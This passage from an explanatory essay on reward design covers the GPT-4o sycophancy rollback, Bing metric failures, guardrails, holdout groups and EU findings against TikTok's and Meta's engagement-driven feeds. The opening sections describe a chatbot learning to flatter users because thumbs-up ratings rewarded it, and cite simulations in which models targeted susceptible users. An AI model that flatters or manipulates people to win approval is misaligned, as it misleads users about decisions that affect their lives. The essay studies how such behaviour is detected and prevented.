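An invented case shows how a useful signal can tip the balance. A user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles. A candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1 - w$, the flattering response wins when

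$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \;\Longrightarrow\; w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Below that weight, the model learns to be candid, and the thumbs seem to do no harm.

OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch:

- Its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
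- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically flag sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against positive signals from users. It launched the update because of those signals, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test too.

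The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was behaving badly. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

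OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

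Both accounts come from OpenAI and give no measurements. The company changed several things at once and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also doesn't say whether the model singled out susceptible users, as models did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Still, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to get this right, and its most direct measure of user approval was misleading.

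### Approval now or judgement later

People give a thumbs up or down within moments of reading a response. The candle-seller approves of the encouraging response before finding out whether anybody buys candles. A year later, the candle-seller might rate the candid response higher, and that later judgement is closer to user utility.

How much the delay matters depends on what the user can see when they answer. Someone comparing two screens can see nearly everything relevant, which may be why Peng and colleagues' participants changed so few choices on a second look. A reader who has just finished an article can rate it fairly well, but can't tell whether it was accurate. Advice about a job, an illness or a marriage is the hardest to rate straight away.

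Asking people what they would change can help them reflect, as giving them time can. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people several generated interfaces and asked what they would keep or change. They suggested 332 changes. Some said that a polished screen looked finished, so changing it wouldn't normally have occurred to them. One said that plain boxes would have made him feel free to alter the design. Software that treated silence as approval would have learned that the screens were fine.

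Reflection doesn't remove every problem. People may still ask to see less of their political opponents, as they did in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. Collecting answers later is also harder in practice, because fewer people respond, some have forgotten the conversation, and those whose plans failed may be the least willing to discuss them.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but check them against users' later judgements. A chat company could survey a random sample of users a week or a month after they asked for advice, to find out whether it had helped. It could then train a model to predict those answers, as Christakopoulou and colleagues did with survey ratings, and give the thumbs ratings less weight for the kinds of question where they disagree with the later answers. OpenAI's accounts don't explain how it planned to measure long-term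 satisfaction.

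## How can a harmful reward be detected?

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results, yet two of the company's main measures of success improved. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first search had failed, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. No software had been trained on these measures, but a system rewarded for either could have learned to make the results worse.

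Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches, so they wanted more distinct queries per month. Kohavi and colleagues split that number into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two factors can respond to the change. Satisfied users come back, which raises sessions per user. But somebody who finds the answer straight away needs only one query, so more queries per session can be a bad sign. Here is an invented breakdown that gives a rise like Bing's:

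| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Results with the bug | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.05 |

The total number of queries rises by 10% even though people return less often and need more queries per session. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user. They would reduce queries per session only if users still complete their tasks, since a drop can also mean that people gave up.

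Splitting the news app's reading time in the same way shows that gallery C leads only on seconds per click, not on clicks.

### Guardrails and alarms

A guardrail metric is one that a team monitors without optimising, and the team stops a launch if it worsens. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, explains that Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, because optimising revenue alone could lead to "plastering the web site with ads".

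A guardrail is most useful if it measures something the reward leaves out. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT update relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped train it. By contrast, LinkedIn's failed notification learner caused a loss that showed up in the count of weekly visitors but not in total visits.

The usual rule is to launch if no guardrail gets significantly worse, which is too lenient when the test is small. In the news app, the teasing headline A brings back 0.62 fewer readers per 100 showings than the useful article B. With 10,000 showings of each, a test would detect that loss only about 14% of the time, so A would usually pass. A stricter rule is to decide in advance how large a loss is tolerable and launch only if the data rule out a larger one. In this test the margin of error is about 1.4 readers per 100, so the team would know it needs more data.

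Adding guardrails makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer didn't make the estimates for several of Bing's key metrics any more precise, so waiting doesn't always help.

Unusually good results should also trigger an alarm. In slides titled *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi notes that sessions per user hardly changes in most Bing experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.25%. A 2% gain would be eight standard deviations from the average, so it almost certainly means that something is broken. Some surprising gains are real, though. Kohavi's later book, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that set off a "revenue too high" alert within hours. The layout had in fact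 raised Bing's revenue by 12%, and key measures of user experience didn't get significantly worse.

Sometimes a reward goes up only because the logging changed. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which extra code slowed the page slightly after each click on a search result, but users seemed to click more. A browser often leaves a page before it reports the click, so a short delay lets more reports through. A learner rewarded for logged clicks could learn to select slower pages for this reason alone.

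### Separating novelty from what users learn

People may click on a new button out of curiosity and ignore it a month later. They may also learn something lasting, for example that the ads on a site are rarely worth a click. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how Google measured such lasting changes.

Running a test for longer doesn't isolate the lasting effects of a change on users, because the change's direct effect also varies with the season and with other updates. Google's team added a post-period. After several months, they gave both groups the same page again, so any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced before.

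This method gives an answer only after the treatment has ended, so the team added another group to follow the change as it happened. Each day, they took a fresh random sample of the users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. They compared this sample with users who had seen the new version all along. Both groups were looking at the same page, so the difference between them showed how longer exposure had changed users' behaviour. For a new button, that difference would include the novelty wearing off.

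In ten tests of changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If half of such a change happens in the first 30 days, only about 28% of it has happened by the end of a two-week test. The rest can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 8% at first, but users end up clicking 10% less readily. Revenue is then 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 of what it was, a loss of almost 3%.

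Google acted on its results in 2011 by changing the ranking of ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. Because Google sells ads, it had little reason to make such a large cut without strong evidence.

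During the test, users learn about the interface and the software learns about them, so two groups may get different screens even after the team restores the old reward. Comparing the groups in this post-period shows what people have learned only if the software treats both groups alike, for instance by ignoring everything it logged during the test.

### Holdout groups

Harm can also build up from launches that each look harmless. If twenty launches in a year each lower return visits by 0.05%, ordinary tests are unlikely to detect any of these drops, but together they reduce return visits by about 1%. A long-running holdout group can reveal the total. Collis describes Facebook's holdout group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Its users get none of the changes the company is testing, which lets the company measure the cumulative effect of those changes.

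Holdouts on social feeds probably understate some harms. If a new reward leads authors to write angrier posts, people in the holdout will see those posts too.

Keeping people on an old version can also hurt them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The review found that the company had withheld a safety change, meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, from about 10% of its users. A 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 had been in that group. This doesn't prove that the change would have saved him, but it's a strong reason to exempt safety measures from holdouts and to give each holdout an end date.

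### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A team that can't wait three months for every decision can use its past long tests to find out which early measures predict the eventual result. For past experiment $j$, let $L_j$ be the long-term effect and $S_{jk}$ the early effect on measure $k$. A simple version fits weights $\beta_k$ so that

$$L_j \approx \sum_k \beta_k S_{jk}$$

and then scores new changes with those weights. The comparison has to be across experiments. Across users, clicks nearly always go with return visits, because keen users do more of everything, but this doesn't show that raising clicks would bring anybody back.

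Google built a model of this kind from its advertising studies and used it to set the goal for its ads system. Each data point required a study of about three months, so there were very few. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that standard checks can overstate a model's accuracy when several experiments tested similar changes. For example, if five of fifteen studies varied the number of ads, a model fitted to four of those five can easily predict the fifth, so a fairer check leaves out all five at once.

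The model leaves out changes to the interface because these proved much harder to understand. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the method to layouts and menus.

### What a replayed log can't show

Replaying the log, as in the news app's "always show B" estimate, requires very few resources and exposes no users to a bad policy. But it can't evaluate anything the old policy never showed or measure results that nobody recorded.

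Replaying the log also works badly for long sequences. The news app showed B with a probability of 1 in 30, so the chance that it showed B on five visits in a row is about 1 in 24 million, and the log will almost never contain a user who experienced that. A replay that treats each visit separately avoids this problem by assuming that the first four showings have no effect on the fifth, so its estimate leaves out effects such as annoyance, habit and changing tastes.

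Replays are more useful for finding out what a new reward would favour. A team can rescore old items under the new reward and have people look at the ones that rise the most. A worthless item that scores very well will be near the top of that list, even if it hardly affects the average score.

### A test sequence for a new reward

A team could take these steps before it changes a reward:

1. Write down what the reward leaves out, and choose guardrails that cover it, each with the largest acceptable loss.
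2. Rescore old logs with the new reward and inspect the items or layouts that gain most.
3. Run a test in which both groups get the same version. Any difference points to faulty logging or to habits left over from an earlier experiment.
4. Try the new reward on a small random group. Split every gain into its factors, and ask a random sample of both groups whether the interface served them well.
5. Keep the test running for months with a daily fresh sample for comparison, then finish with a post-period.
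6. Launch with a small, temporary holdout, and repeat the survey whenever the weights change.

The survey in step 4 is the part that companies seem most likely to skip, judging by the published tests of carousels and notifications.

### Audits from outside

Outsiders can study only what the software does. The audit of Twitter's ranking did this by asking users about the tweets they were shown. Amnesty International looked at what TikTok recommends to children who engage with videos about mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings. The findings show that the feed can do this, but not how many children it happens to.

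The European Commission, the EU's executive, has more power. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their design creates and take effective steps to reduce them. In 2026 the Commission published three sets of preliminary findings about interface features or ranking: *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) gives more detail on the changes the Commission asked for in November.

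| Date and service | What the Commission objects to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| February 6: TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised recommendations | Disable features such as infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| July 10: Instagram and Facebook | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
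| November 6: TikTok's "For You" feed | Recommending more of whatever a user interacts with, and putting viewing time ahead of requests to see less | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, and test the algorithm regularly |

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok had yet to respond formally in mid-November, and the case was still at the preliminary stage in early December. The July findings against Meta were also preliminary, and Meta could inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing. In each case, the Commission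 could issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The legal outcome is uncertain. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and their importance mainly strategic and symbolic.

In February the Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding how often people open the app, which the Commission treats as a possible sign of compulsive use. Bing's sessions per user is nearly the same measure, and the Kuaishou team counted a rise in app opens as a success. Frequent visits can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the product. A search ends when the user has an answer, so frequent returns suggest that the answers were good, but a feed has no such end point. A team therefore can't simply copy a guardrail from another product. For a feed, it might separately count visits in the middle of the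 night, or visits by people who have set themselves a time limit.

The November case comes closest to challenging the reward itself. Martin reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they were looking for harm caused by repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

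A weighted sum can easily produce that last result, because enough points for predicted viewing time will outweigh the penalty for a video the user has asked not to see. Removing viewing time would prevent this but also discard most of the information on a screen where videos start automatically. A narrower change would let the software use viewing time to predict what people say they want, without rewarding viewing time itself. The Commission's wording seems to rule that out as well. The KIDS Act, a proposed EU law, is looser, since it would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

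American lawsuits have also targeted these designs. TikTok recently settled in Alabama, but Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### What outsiders can't see

The officials said they had enough evidence without the exact algorithm. Such evidence may be enough to show that a feed repeats harmful material, but it's much harder to work out why, and each cause needs a different fix. The reward might increase with viewing time, the software might have too few other videos to choose from, or a filter meant to add variety might be too weak.

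According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's own risk report doesn't show whether the risk of rabbit holes is under control. The report describes software that breaks up runs of similar videos but doesn't state how much repetition the software allows. As evidence that the risk is under control, TikTok cites the removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

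Independent researchers have even less information. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily faulted TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA*. Audits also go out of date. The Commission spent two and a half years developing its methods for the TikTok investigation, while X raised its penalty for "not interested" four times in a few months.

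To test a reward properly, auditors would need its formula, a log of the interface's choices with the probability of each, and the results of the company's experiments and holdouts. They could then estimate what people would have seen under another reward, and check whether users who were never exposed to the current one behave differently. They would still have to ask users which version served them better, unless the company had already done so.
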